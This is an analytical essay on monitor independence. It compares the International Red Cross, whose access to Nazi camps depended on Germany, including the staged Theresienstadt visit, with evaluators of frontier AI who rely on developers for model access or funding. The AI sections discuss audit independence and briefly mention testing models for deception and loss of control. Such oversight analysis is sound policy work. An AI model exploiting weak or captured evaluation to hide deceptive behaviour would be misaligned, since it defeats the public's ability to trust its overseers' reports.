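# When a monitor depends on the party it watches: the Red Cross after 1945 and AI auditors funded by developers

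## What makes a monitor independent, and how it can lose that independence

A monitor is a person or body that checks another party's conduct and reports on it to people who cannot check for themselves. Company auditors and food-testing laboratories are monitors. So were the delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private body in Geneva, when they visited prison camps in Nazi Germany. A small group of organisations now does similar work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each of these monitors needs something from the party it watches, such as a fee, permission to visit or a login. The question is when that need makes it impossible for outsiders to learn anything from the monitor's report.

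Critics have long cited the ICRC as a warning. It inspected camps in Germany and kept silent about much of what it knew, and after 1945 it came close to being abolished, though it had recovered its legal role by 1949. The German government controlled the ICRC's access to the camps but did not fund it. Anyone applying the case to AI therefore has to first test the seemingly obvious lesson that an auditor who depends on a developer's money will be lenient with the developer and then lose the public's trust.

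### What a report is worth to its reader

Suppose half the houses on a street have damp. A careful surveyor gives a clean report to nine in ten of the dry houses and one in ten of the damp ones, so a buyer who sees a clean report can be 90 per cent sure that the house is dry. But if the surveyor hopes for more work from the seller and passes nine in ten of the damp houses too, a buyer who sees a clean report can be only 50 per cent sure, as he was before reading it. Even if the report is accurate, it is worthless to him, because the surveyor would have been just as likely to pass the house if it were damp.

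A monitor is usually called "captured" when its judgement or reporting comes to serve the party it watches, whether or not anyone intends it. A surveyor, for example, can be captured without taking a bribe or even noticing that he has started to inspect less carefully.

Suspicion alone does part of the same damage. Even if the surveyor is honest, the buyer may think there is a 50 per cent chance that the seller controls him. The buyer then expects a damp house to get a clean report half the time, and a clean report raises his confidence that the house is dry from 50 to only about 64 per cent. A bad report still makes him about 83 per cent sure of damp, because a surveyor controlled by the seller would seldom write one. A monitor under suspicion can therefore still alarm people fairly well, but it has mostly lost the ability to reassure them.

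Accountants therefore distinguish two kinds of independence. A monitor is independent in fact when the watched party does not influence its findings, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would have no reason to suspect such influence. If a driving examiner tests his niece and marks her as he would a stranger, he is independent in fact but not in appearance, because anyone who knows they are related has reason to doubt the result. An examiner who secretly takes a bribe from a stranger appears independent but is not.

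The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets standards for auditors of public programmes, requires auditors both to be independent and to appear so. Its test of appearance is what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude, so idle gossip does not count. Appearance is a matter of degree. The Journal of Accountancy compares a single share in a client across the country, owned by the child of an audit firm partner, which would trouble hardly anyone, with 10,000 shares owned by the partner's parents. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that accurate accounts are not enough, because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate". The SEC's *Background Information* (2000), a paper from the US stock-market regulator, quotes the judgment.

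### Payment, access and sponsors

Payment dependence means that the monitor's income comes from the party it watches. Examples include a surveyor hired by the seller and an ordinary company auditor. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), treats this as a basic conflict of interest because the auditor is supposed to serve the public, but the corporation is the client, and auditors like to keep clients happy.

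Access dependence means that the monitor can work only as long as the watched party lets it in. A football reporter may draw his whole salary from his newspaper and still need the club's pass to reach the dressing room. If he writes a harsh piece and the club withdraws the pass, his readers will probably just read less about the club without learning why. Company auditing has a remedy, which the Supreme Court described in the same 1984 judgment, available at FindLaw. An auditor who concludes that management is holding back relevant information cannot give a clean opinion. The auditor must give a qualified opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one, and each of these warns investors.

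A monitor can also depend on a sponsor, often a government, that has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the watched party. For example, a town's building inspector may work under a mayor who has promised voters a new stadium by spring. The stadium's owner does not pay the inspector and cannot keep him off the site, but the mayor sets the inspector's budget.

GAO gives its auditors a similar list of threats to independence. Heavy reliance on income from one audited body is a "self-interest" threat. Outside interference with the scope of an audit, or a threat to replace an auditor who disagrees, is "undue influence". An auditor's place inside the government it audits is a "structural" threat. Two other threats on the list, both of which matter for the ICRC, can arise without pressure from anyone: familiarity, which grows out of long or close association, and bias, which can simply be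 loyalty to a group.

### The Red Cross in 1939

Several organisations shared the red cross emblem when war broke out in September 1939. The oldest was the ICRC, which grew out of a committee that five Genevans formed in 1863 to help wounded soldiers. Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, describes it as a private association with an exclusively Swiss membership and, before the war, a small office. The National Societies, such as the American and the German Red Cross, belonged to individual countries. In 1919 the societies of the main Allied powers founded a federation, the League of Red Cross Societies, which at first did not include the societies of the defeated countries. The ICRC feared that the League would become a rival. Statutes of 1928 divided the work between the two, but from then on a government that lost faith in the all-Swiss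 Committee could turn to another international Red Cross body.

International law gave the ICRC a firm basis for its work only where soldiers were concerned. The Geneva Convention of 1929 protected prisoners of war, but the law of the time had no provisions to protect civilian populations in wartime, according to the ICRC's own research guide to the period. Germany and the Western Allies agreed to treat enemy civilians who were on their territory when the fighting began much like prisoners of war, but this status did not extend to a German Jew or a French resister in a concentration camp.

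Besides its powers under law, the ICRC had what it called a right of initiative. This clause in its statutes let it take up any humanitarian task in keeping with its traditional role. Its president, Max Huber, told German journalists in 1940 that this "lack of rights" was perhaps the secret of the organisation's strength. An organisation without a fixed mandate can offer help anywhere, but a government can refuse the offer. Belligerents kept the ICRC out of certain camps, and when German authorities did let a delegate into the Theresienstadt ghetto in June 1944, they staged what he saw.

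So the ICRC depended on Germany for access, but its money came from elsewhere. De Haller, the Swiss government's delegate for international relief, listed the sources in a letter of October 1945, later printed in a Swiss edition of diplomatic documents as *Finanzielle Bedürfnisse des IKRK* (de Haller 1997). The Swiss state gave 200,000 francs in September 1939 and three million in May 1942. Red Cross societies and some belligerent governments, which the letter does not name, then balanced the budget for a while, and in July 1944 the Swiss government promised to step in if the ICRC ran short. The only German gift in the letter, two million dated 6 May 1945, came in the last days of the war in Europe, and the Swiss authorities blocked it.

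The ICRC handled a much larger volume of goods in parcels for prisoners of war. The American Red Cross alone transported supplies worth an estimated 168 million dollars for Allied prisoners, and according to Farré the Allies funded most of the parcel system. If money alone had biased the ICRC, we would expect it to have favoured the United States and Britain. Even so, Golay (1990) concludes in *Le financement de l'aide humanitaire*, a thesis on the ICRC's finances, that the organisation had never escaped its reliance on donors.

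Historians disagree about the Swiss government's role as sponsor. Farré writes that officials in Bern saw the ICRC as an instrument of Swiss foreign policy, which was not at all how the Committee saw itself. The older view among historians is that the ICRC depended on the Swiss state. Isabelle Vonèche Cardia, whose book the ICRC summarises in its guide, instead stresses how similar the two were in outlook and values. The distinction matters when looking for a remedy. A different sponsor might have helped if Bern put pressure on the ICRC, but it would not have helped if the two simply thought alike, a problem closer to what GAO calls bias.

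The ICRC's visits did a monitor's work, though it is open to question whether the ICRC was a monitor in the full sense. It insists that it brought protection and relief and was never a commission of enquiry. But people outside Germany had little to go on besides neutral intermediaries. The US congressional Committee on Military Affairs (1945) wrote that before the invasion it knew nothing about the treatment of prisoners of war inside Germany except what came through the neutral Swiss.

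### AI developers and their evaluators

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, or substantially extends what such models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best. An evaluator is a body that tests an AI model or reviews a developer's evidence, whether or not it has a formal duty to report to the public. Typically the developer gives the evaluator access to a model, sometimes before release. The evaluator then tries to find out what the model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and, increasingly, what it tends to do, such as deceive people. The developer may fix some of the problems and include some of the findings in the system card, a document it publishes alongside a new model.

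An auditor is an evaluator who formally checks a developer against stated criteria and gives an opinion that others rely on. The opinion's value depends on those criteria. By late 2025, the AI developer Anthropic had committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of its safety policy, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the company limited these to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean review of that kind would show that Anthropic had followed its own steps, but not whether those steps work.

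The public mostly cannot check AI developers for itself, and Brundage and colleagues give several reasons. Much of the relevant information is confidential, some of it rightly, because it could help criminals get round a model's safeguards. Published results often omit the test conditions, and readers cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, under contracts that outsiders rarely see. They also keep changing their systems, so a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

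Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most AI evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with more access relied on developers' goodwill for it, and sometimes for funding as well. Participation was voluntary, and a few developers accounted for most of it. Many of these researchers work for evaluators, and they argue for a bigger auditing industry, from which their employers might gain. But their account of evaluators' dependence is easier to believe because it is awkward for their own field.

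A monitor can depend on developers for access without being paid by them. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. The companies do give it access to their models and a significant quantity of free "tokens", the units in which developers meter and sell the use of a model. Free tokens are worth money, so the separation between access and payment is not perfect. But METR's position looks more like that of the ICRC, which needed its hosts to let it in, than like that of an accounting firm that bills the client it audits.

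### What different kinds of evidence can show

The history of the ICRC can show how access, silence and mistrust followed one another in one organisation that kept good archives, but not how often this happens. By October 1945 the ICRC was also running out of money, with about two million francs in hand and costs of a million a month, so a historian has to work out which of its troubles came from its conduct towards Germany.

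Economists can work out when a monitor who cares about both fees and reputation would benefit from slanting a report. Their conclusions depend on what they assume the monitor wants and on whether anyone will ever find out the truth.

Experiments come closest to establishing cause and effect. If researchers randomly assign who pays an auditor, then send someone else to repeat the measurements (a back-check), they can attribute a difference in honesty to the change in payment. But each such result comes from one industry in one place, and most of those settings are very different from an AI laboratory.

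Records from finance, factories and dams cover many more cases, with real money and sometimes lives at stake. But they are hard to interpret because companies often choose their auditors. A firm with something to hide may look for a lenient auditor, and a soft report would then result from that choice as much as from the fee the firm pays.

For AI, the main evidence so far comes from papers, policies and disclosures by evaluators and developers. These are good sources on who pays and who grants access, but much weaker on whether the arrangement has changed a finding, because the people best placed to know usually wrote them.

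## How the Red Cross watched Nazi Germany, 1933 to 1945

Appeals for prisoners in German concentration camps began to reach the ICRC in spring 1933, soon after the Nazis opened Dachau, their first regular camp. That April, a Jewish refugee wrote, "I beg you again in the name of the prisoners – Help! Help!" The historian Gerald Steinacher quotes the letter in *The Red Cross in Nazi Germany*, a book extract published by Oxford University Press. Max Huber, the ICRC's president, and his colleagues agreed that such prisoners were their concern, but they could see the camps only if the German government let them in.

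Most of what historians know about the next twelve years comes from the ICRC's own minutes, letters and delegates' reports. In the 1980s the ICRC opened these files to Jean-Claude Favez, a Geneva historian, whose study appeared in English as *The Red Cross and the Holocaust*. Other researchers got access only in the second half of the 1990s. The files are good evidence of what the Committee asked for and what the Germans answered, but weaker evidence of motives, because people at a meeting tend to give the reasons they are willing to have on record. No archive can show what Germany would have done if the ICRC had acted differently.

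### Dachau

The Swedish Red Cross was the first to push for an inspection. When its leader, Prince Carl, raised the subject of the camps, the German Red Cross replied that the food and housing were satisfactory and that most inmates lived better than they had at home. It invited him to come and see. According to *The Red Cross and the Holocaust* (Favez, 1999), Huber undermined the Swedish effort by getting the German society to reassure the Swedes discreetly. He also got it to give the police the names of prisoners whose relatives were looking for them. He hoped to strengthen his old friends in the German Red Cross, and the arrangement kept the ICRC from looking indifferent.

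In spring 1935 the ICRC's Commission for Political Prisoners proposed a much bolder approach, in which the ICRC would threaten to publish both its request and the refusal if a government refused a visit. The Commission did not think a failed attempt would hurt the ICRC's standing. It wrote, "What damages its authority is doing nothing or acting with excessive prudence."

Carl Burckhardt, a Committee member who handled much of its German business, was less sure. In September 1935 he warned his colleagues that it was "dangerous to occupy oneself" with the camps, because the Nazis would use a visit to present conditions there as excellent. He had recently heard of murders there. He also pointed out that the ICRC had no leverage over Berlin. In a war it could remind each side that the enemy held prisoners too, but no foreign government held Germans whom Berlin might want to protect by treating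 its own citizens better.

He went anyway, in late October, to Lichtenburg, Esterwegen and Dachau. He seems to have had a fair chance to learn something. Jean Pictet, a wartime secretary to Huber and later the ICRC's vice-president, told the French film-maker Claude Lanzmann that Burckhardt spoke to 24 detainees without witnesses at one camp where conditions were particularly bad. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) holds the interview, and an English version is in its *Transcript of the Shoah Interview with Jean Pictet* (2011).

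Burckhardt's report was nevertheless mild. He complained mainly that the camps mixed political prisoners with common criminals and that the Gestapo, the secret police, decided how long each man stayed. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the SS security service, answered that National Socialists put political criminals on the same level as professional ones. Burckhardt had promised the Germans not to publish his report, so nobody outside could compare it with refugees' accounts. In May 1936 he returned as an official guest, on Hitler's orders, and praised the regime's roads and social housing as "positively Faustian". Favez cannot tell whether he meant it or was being polite.

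Three years after Burckhardt's inspection, another Committee member, Colonel Guillaume Favre, visited Dachau with a doctor. His instructions were to put himself "in a position to reassure public opinion", on the grounds that it had been misled by alarming rumours that were "very probably groundless". In a report that also went unpublished, Favre wrote that he disliked the idea of a concentration camp but found this one "a model of its kind" in how it was built and run.

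It's hard to call this an inspection in the ordinary sense, since the ICRC had more or less written the conclusion before Favre set out. Favez attributes the wording to Huber's "weary prudence" and the Committee's hope of a diplomatic breakthrough, not to any German demand. The breakthrough never came. According to Pictet, the ICRC then asked to see every camp, and when Germany refused, it declined to make any more partial visits.

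### The German Red Cross as go-between

Because the camps held mostly German citizens, the ICRC thought it proper to follow the usual Red Cross practice of working through the national society, so it sent its inquiries about SS prisoners to the German Red Cross. In Germany this practice was close to useless. The German Red Cross had submitted to the regime in 1933 so that the Nazis would not close it. From 1937 its leader was Ernst Robert Grawitz, an SS general deeply implicated in the murder of disabled people and in medical experiments on camp prisoners. In the Oxford University Press extract, Steinacher concludes that the society had become a Nazi medical unit serving the armed forces. Even Walther Georg Hartmann, the ICRC's main contact there, who had a reputation as a moderate, had belonged to the Nazi Party since 1933.

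The German Red Cross answered fewer and fewer of the ICRC's inquiries. In December 1938, after the pogroms of Kristallnacht, the ICRC approached it on behalf of political and racial detainees and was refused twelve days later. In August 1941 the German Red Cross suspended inquiries about concentration camps. In April 1942 it wrote that the authorities would give no more information about "non-Aryans" deported from the occupied territories, and, according to Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period*, it asked the ICRC to stop inquiring.

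Pictet told Lanzmann that the refusal to give any news of these prisoners first made the ICRC suspicious. By spring 1942, the Committee knew that Germany was deporting people and would not account for the Jews among them, although nobody in Geneva had been able to look inside a camp in the east.

### Why the visits to prisoners of war worked

By contrast, the Geneva Convention entitled ICRC delegates to visit the camps for British, American and other Western soldiers. Germany had a strong reason to honour it, because the Allies held German soldiers and could retaliate. Delegates could hear complaints about cold barracks or thin rations and ask for improvements. Pictet recalled that the death rate among Western Allied prisoners was normal.

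On the Eastern Front this arrangement failed completely. The ICRC offered its services to both sides the day after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but Moscow did not respond. Delegates could inspect camps for British prisoners but not camps for Soviet prisoners, whom the Germans were killing or leaving to die in enormous numbers. Pictet added that Germany did not apply the Conventions to countries it considered to have "disappeared". Nazi racial policy explains much of the difference, but the contrast also suggests that the delegates did well in the West largely because Germany had something to lose there.

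The money for this work came overwhelmingly from Germany's enemies. According to Pictet, the Allied powers paid for more than three billion Swiss francs' worth of relief to Allied prisoners in Germany, and the Swiss government supplied half of the ICRC's own resources. A typical American parcel went from Philadelphia to Lisbon on a ship flying the ICRC flag, then through Switzerland to Germany in a sealed rail car. The Allies were blockading Germany and did not want to feed its army, but they let the parcels through because prisoners signed receipts and delegates visited the camps.

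So the ICRC was inspecting partly on behalf of those who paid for the relief. Farré concludes that Allied demands essentially determined its wartime activity. Yet Allied funding could also make the ICRC gentler towards Germany. The Allied governments most wanted the ICRC to provide food and protection for their own soldiers, and Germany could end both by expelling the delegates, so it could put pressure on the ICRC without funding it.

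The scale of the ICRC's two relief programmes shows that it gave soldiers priority over deportees. Soldiers from the Western Allied countries received over 24 million parcels through the ICRC during the war. For deportees in the concentration camps, Farré accepts a figure of 751,000 parcels, most of them sent in the last months of the war. The ICRC later gave a total of more than 1.6 million, but that included parcels handed out after Germany surrendered. Farré notes that the higher estimates date from a time when the ICRC was already being criticised for doing too little.

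### The appeal of October 1942

In 1942 the ICRC's delegation in Berlin reported that the Germans were deporting Jews from the city to the east. The first deportation trains left France the same year. In August Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress's representative in Geneva, received information from the German industrialist Eduard Schulte about a plan to exterminate the Jews of Europe. Pictet told Lanzmann that "it is necessary to distinguish between knowing and believing." He said that in 1942 he knew only of "very bad" camps and did not grasp until 1943 that there was a plan of extermination.

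The Committee considered two responses. One was a confidential note, sent on 24 September, asking Germany to let foreign detainees receive letters and parcels as civilian internees did. The other was a public appeal, which Pictet drafted. He could not later find his first version, but Lanzmann read parts of the toned-down fourth draft aloud to him. It referred to "certain categories" of civilians of various nationalities who had lost their liberty because of the war, and to deportees and hostages whose lives were in danger for acts they had often not committed. The passage did not mention Jews or Germany.

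Even so, 21 of the 23 Committee members at first backed the proposal for an appeal that autumn, according to Arolsen Archives, which draws on Favez. On 14 October they met in plenary session and dropped it. The Spectator's *The ‘rumours’ we chose to ignore*, a book review, describes a two-hour meeting that ended in a nearly unanimous vote for silence. Pictet, who took the minutes but had no vote, seems to attribute the outcome to "those who had the most influence in our group", though the passage is hard to follow in translation.

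Philippe Etter, President of the Swiss Confederation that year, and de Haller, the government's new relief delegate, both had seats on the Committee. In the preface to the English edition, Favez names the October decision as the obvious case of direct intervention by the Swiss state, but adds that such cases were fairly rare. Vonèche Cardia's *Neutralité et engagement* (2012), which draws on archives and interviews with participants, questions the idea that the government manipulated the ICRC into silence. She finds that the two shared an outlook but also competed and bargained with each other, at a time when both feared for their survival.

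These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A head of government who is also a member of the Committee can press his view without manipulating anybody, particularly if most of the other members already share his worries. Switzerland was by then almost surrounded by Axis territory, and Pictet remembered a "constant threat". No one can now know whether the members would have gone ahead if the Swiss government had not intervened.

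The ICRC did speak out on some subjects. Five days before the plenary session, during a dispute over the handcuffing of prisoners after the Dieppe raid, it had reminded both sides to respect the Conventions. In 1943 and 1944 it issued appeals about methods of war, prisoners of war, reprisals and the treatment of partisans. The chronology in Favez lists no such appeal about the deportation of the Jews. On every subject it did take up, the ICRC could address the belligerents together, as if each might be at fault.

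On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned the massacre of the Jews. Thirteen days later an ICRC commission gave up on the September note, which had achieved nothing, and decided to try sending aid directly to deportees. In May and June 1943 it sent fifty parcels. Farré thinks this programme was probably a compromise between members who wanted to help the deportees and others who feared damaging relations with Germany.

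The parcels became possible because Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, decided in late October 1942 to let families send food to some detainees, Germans included. Farré argues that the SS allowed parcels because they helped it maintain a hierarchy of privileges among the prisoners. This suggests that the parcels were not a reward for the Red Cross's silence.

### Theresienstadt

In November 1941 the SS turned Terezín, a fortress town in the occupied Czech lands, into a ghetto called Theresienstadt. It was a transit camp for Jews being sent to the killing sites. The Germans also presented it as a retirement settlement for elderly and prominent Jews, which helped hide what was happening to other Jews. They sent about 155,000 people there. Some 35,000 died in the ghetto of hunger and disease, and 83,000 more died after the SS deported them elsewhere.

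The ICRC's Berlin delegate asked to visit the ghetto in 1942, but Germany refused. Burckhardt pressed the German Red Cross to go instead, hoping to learn whether it was a final destination or a stop on the way east. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, was eager for the visit because he thought it would help conceal the killing. Hartmann and his deputy visited in late June 1943. Hartmann described the conditions as "dreadful" and the ghetto as "frightfully overcrowded", with severely undernourished prisoners and hopelessly inadequate medical care. He told an ICRC official, who passed this on to Geneva and to Riegner in July.

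Hartmann wrote the only broadly accurate Red Cross report on Theresienstadt, even though he was a Nazi Party member and an SS general ran his Red Cross society. A visitor with better credentials wrote a much less accurate report a year later. This is only one case, and the SS had not yet beautified Theresienstadt for visitors when Hartmann saw it. Still, it illustrates that a monitor's formal independence is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular report if the watched party decides what the monitor sees.

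Pressure for another visit came largely from Denmark. The Germans had deported some 450 Danish Jews to the ghetto in October 1943, and the Danish government, king, clergy and Red Cross wanted to know how they were. Eichmann promised the Danes a visit in the spring, and the ICRC renewed its own request.

By early 1944 the ICRC had another reason to get inside. In February the US State Department and the War Refugee Board, which President Roosevelt had set up to rescue persecuted minorities, entrusted it with 100,000 dollars (429,000 Swiss francs) from the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, a relief organisation. The ICRC set aside 119,000 francs of this for parcels to Theresienstadt. Larger shipments from America would have to pass the blockade, and the Allies would allow this only if delegates made visits, as they also required for shipments to prisoners of war.

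Farré therefore sees the visit to Theresienstadt as part of an effort to get food into the camps. For this, the ICRC needed to be able to tell the Allies that a delegate had been there. A harsh report might have ended the ICRC's access and made the Allies doubt that the food was reaching prisoners. Farré asks whether the ICRC consciously played along with German propaganda to win more visits, but leaves the question open.

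The SS meanwhile prepared a staged inspection, meaning a visit whose route, witnesses or setting the inspected party has arranged to mislead. Work on the "beautification" began in February 1944. Guards moved Danish Jews and well-known prisoners into better rooms, had the streets cleaned and renamed, and set up sham shops and a school. In May, to prepare for the Red Cross visit, the SS deported 7,503 people to a special "family camp" at Auschwitz, choosing the sick, the elderly and the disabled because their presence would have undermined the deception.

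By then, a good deal of contrary information was available to the ICRC. It had Hartmann's impressions. Its own population figures for the ghetto left some 30,000 people unaccounted for, and the Germans had reportedly sent them to Auschwitz. A Jewish Agency representative in Geneva had received a list of deportees in a letter from a former Theresienstadt official who was then a prisoner in Auschwitz. On 16 June 1944, a week before the visit, the BBC's European Service reported that the Germans had gassed four thousand Czech Jews from Theresienstadt on 7 March.

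Maurice Rossel, a young ICRC delegate, arrived on 23 June with two Danish officials, Franz Hvass of the foreign ministry and E. Juel-Henningsen, a physician from the ministry of health. They spent eight hours in the ghetto on a route the SS had fixed, and saw a football match and a children's opera. They could talk only to Danish Jews and selected representatives, including Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council. The SS had Eppstein play the town's mayor and gave him a script, false statistics and a limousine, with an SS man posing as his driver. Eppstein called Theresienstadt "a normal country town". He still had a black eye from a beating by the commandant, and at some point he tried to tell Rossel that there was "no way out" for the prisoners.

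Rossel reported that conditions in the ghetto were good, even better than for civilians in the surrounding territory, and that nobody was deported from it. He brought back 36 photographs, which *L'illusion de l'objectif* (Farré and Schubert, 2009) treats as evidence of the ICRC's attitude to the genocide. When Johannes von Schwarzenberg, responsible for aid to camp prisoners, asked about the missing 30,000, Rossel had no explanation.

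The two Danes followed the same route and saw the same staged scenes, but they were more careful. They expressed sympathy for the prisoners and wrote that it was an "open question" whether Theresienstadt was a transit camp. Although they did not discover the truth either, their caution makes it difficult to blame Rossel's report entirely on the staging, because he could at least have written that there were things he could not check.

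Farré and Schubert take the ICRC's choice of such an inexperienced delegate as a sign of indifference to Jewish suffering. Favez gives a more favourable explanation, that the SS wanted Burckhardt or another senior figure, and the ICRC feared that a famous visitor would lend weight to Nazi propaganda. Even if Favez is right, a junior delegate was probably less likely to challenge his hosts.

Pictet told Lanzmann that Rossel "was not duped" but had simply written down what he saw, and that the ICRC had left the report in a drawer. Lanzmann reasonably asked what the point was of reporting what one sees if what one sees is false, and Pictet had no real answer. Parts of the report had in fact leaked to the World Jewish Congress, which protested at the inaccuracies and asked for another visit. Lanzmann also interviewed Rossel in 1979. Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022), a Belgian remembrance association,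 says that Rossel toured the ghetto without detecting what was really going on.

Pictet also wrongly recalled that Theresienstadt was the only concentration camp the ICRC visited during the war before its last phase. Farré lists visits to Buchenwald in August 1940, to Buchenwald and Dachau again in the summer of 1944, and by Rossel to Auschwitz that September. But these visits were usually no more than a meeting with the camp's officers, and Farré writes that the ICRC was "probably allowing itself to be duped".

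The delegates could not make sure that prisoners ate the food in the parcels. Survivors of Mauthausen said that guards had forced them to sign receipts for parcels and then kept the contents. Former prisoners from Sachsenhausen estimated that a quarter of the parcels there went to guards or to the detainees' own representatives. The signed receipts were supposed to satisfy the Allies, but they did not prove that prisoners had received the food.

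In September and October 1944 the SS deported another 18,400 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz. Rabbi Leo Baeck, who survived the ghetto, said the Red Cross visit had a devastating effect on morale: "We felt forgotten and forsaken." ICRC delegates came again in April 1945, when Allied armies were already liberating other camps, and repeated Rossel's mistaken findings.

### Was silence the price of access?

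Pictet gave Lanzmann a careful defence of the wartime policy, and parts of it are strong. He first pointed out that the ICRC had no treaty right to visit civilian detainees, so it depended on German goodwill and "ran up against a wall" of state sovereignty. The Committee also worried about its neutrality. According to a passage Favez quotes in his introduction, help for Jews must not look like taking a position on a country's internal legislation. In April 1943 the ICRC told the British Foreign Office that the governments concerned regarded the Jewish question as strictly a matter of domestic politics.

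This explains why Germany could turn the delegates away, but not why the ICRC kept quiet about it. The Committee had long claimed a right to act in situations that treaties did not cover, and its own Commission had decided in 1935 that this right extended to political prisoners. On neutrality, Favez remarks that the ICRC itself did not distinguish between Jews and those the Nazis called Aryans, and that the trouble was that others did.

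The fear of losing access to prisoners of war was a more defensible reason to vote against the appeal. According to Pictet, the Germans had made a veiled threat to expel the delegation if the ICRC pressed too hard over civilians, and there were rumours that Hitler would renounce the Geneva Conventions. Hundreds of thousands of captured soldiers relied on the ICRC's parcels and visits. Lanzmann doubted that Germany would have let them starve, and Germany did have to consider its own men in Allied hands. But in 1942 Germany still held most of the prisoners, and nobody in Geneva could be sure how Hitler would react.

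The argument weakened over time. As the Allies captured more Germans, Germany had more to lose from a breakdown of the Conventions. The killing also became much better known. A decision that was defensible in October 1942 therefore needed new reasons in 1943 and again in 1944.

Pictet's other main argument was that the benefits of an appeal were "totally hypothetical". The Allied declaration of December 1942 supports him, since the deportations continued after it. The toned-down draft might have achieved even less. Yet the SS spent months preparing Theresienstadt for one Swiss delegate and two Danes, which suggests that it cared what neutral observers wrote. Even if an appeal had not stopped the killing, it might have persuaded people who dismissed the Allied statements as war propaganda, including some who still had time to hide or to shelter others. Both this possibility and the Committee's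 belief that an appeal would do nothing are speculative.

He had one further objection. The ICRC protested only about facts that its delegates had observed, and he thought it could not accuse a government based on rumours. Lanzmann called this a vicious circle, because the delegates had to enter the camps to verify the rumours, but the Germans kept them out, and when the Germans did let them in, they controlled what the delegates saw.

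The Commission had found a way out of this circle in 1935. The ICRC could have announced that it had asked to see the camps and Germany had refused, or that Germany would no longer answer questions about Jews. It knew both facts at first hand. Such a statement would have resembled a company auditor's refusal to give an opinion, which warns investors without proving fraud. Germany might still have retaliated, but it would have had less provocation to cite. Favez regrets that the thinking of 1935 did not guide the ICRC in the 1940s.

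The best evidence for the ICRC's policy of keeping its access comes from the last weeks of the war. Delegates gave food to prisoners on forced marches, and some stayed inside camps to try to ensure a peaceful handover. In Theresienstadt, Paul Dunant oversaw the transition after the German guards left. By an internal count from June 1945, the ICRC had transported 6,098 people out. The Swedish Red Cross, which had its own channel to Himmler, got out about 17,000, although many were Scandinavians, whom the Germans treated better. Farré credits the delegates with courage but judges that the ICRC never managed a genuine humanitarian operation for the deportees.

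Favez concluded that the ICRC "really should have spoken out". Farré complains that the long argument over this sentence has drawn historians away from the practical side of relief, such as visas, trucks and the control of distribution. That is a reasonable complaint about research, but it does not refute Favez's verdict. Pictet told Lanzmann that he would have wanted the appeal to go out, and that the policy of prudence "did not pay off". He said he was judging after the fact, but he had also favoured the appeal in 1942, as had nearly all the members when they were first consulted. The case against the decision not to issue it therefore does not rest only on hindsight.

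The ICRC slowly came to a similar view. After years of defending its record, it let Favez into the archives, and in 2005, sixty years after the liberation of Auschwitz, it called the episode the "greatest failure" in its history. In 2015 its president, Peter Maurer, said at a commemoration in Geneva that the ICRC had failed to protect civilians, most notably the Jews, and had "lost its moral compass", according to The Forward's *Red Cross Admits World War II Failings as Holocaust Spread*. He did not blame German pressure alone, and said the ICRC had kept up the illusion that the Third Reich was a "regular partner", a state that occasionally broke the rules, as any army might.

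## What happened to the Red Cross after 1945

The ICRC did not publicly admit until the 1990s that its silence about the Holocaust was a moral defeat, but others accused it as soon as the camps were liberated. In May 1945 a survivor asked, "Where, above all, was the International Red Cross Committee?" (quoted in the Jewish Journal's 2017 review of Steinacher's book *Humanitarians at War*). Many now claim that such suspicion made the ICRC lose its place as the world's main humanitarian agency.

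The ICRC played only a small part in relief after the war, came close to losing its legal mandate under the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross statutes, and spent decades shut out of wars involving Communist governments. Governments could refuse to let delegates in without ending the mandate. The three setbacks happened at different times and, for the most part, had different causes.

### Relief passes to the Allies

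The United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) dominated post-war relief. "United Nations" then meant the wartime alliance against Germany and its partners. In September 1941 the Allies formed a committee to work out what occupied Europe would need after the war, and in January 1942 the Soviet Union opened talks about an international relief organisation. Forty-four governments signed UNRRA's founding agreement at the White House in November 1943.

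UNRRA was founded seven months before Rossel toured Theresienstadt and eighteen months before the accusations of 1945. By the time it was founded, the ICRC had dropped its appeal about the deportations, but only in private. The main disputes among UNRRA's founders did not concern the Red Cross. They were about which countries would sit on UNRRA's central committee and whether it could work in a country without the local authorities' consent.

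After the First World War, private charities had done most of the relief work while famine and typhus spread in the east. This time the Allies wanted governments to be in charge, so they founded a new agency, UNRRA. It cost about 3.7 billion dollars, of which the United States paid 2.7 billion. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China made up its central committee.

American politicians wanted more control than even this arrangement gave them. By the end of 1946 members of Congress were complaining that UNRRA spent American money in Communist countries, and a 1947 memorandum on future aid said that the United States "must run this show". Donors who found UNRRA too independent were very unlikely to give billions to a private committee of Swiss citizens, whatever it had done during the war.

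UNRRA also excluded neutral countries. Count Folke Bernadotte, who led the Swedish Red Cross's rescue mission to the German camps in 1945, explained in his memoir *Instead of arms* (1948) that Sweden could not join because the statutes admitted only Allied nations. The rule applied to every neutral country, whatever it had done, so it can't have been a judgment of the ICRC's record.

Still, the rule applied to states. UNRRA worked with dozens of voluntary organisations, and the ICRC, which had helped refugees in the 1920s, hoped for a share of the work. Palmieri (2012), in *Le Comité international de la Croix-Rouge et les organisations pour les réfugiés*, finds that the ICRC kept in contact with UNRRA and then with the International Refugee Organization, which inherited much of UNRRA's work with refugees. The results fell far short of the ICRC's hopes. Suspicion may have contributed, since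 an Allied official choosing among charities had reason to prefer one that nobody accused of being soft on Germany.

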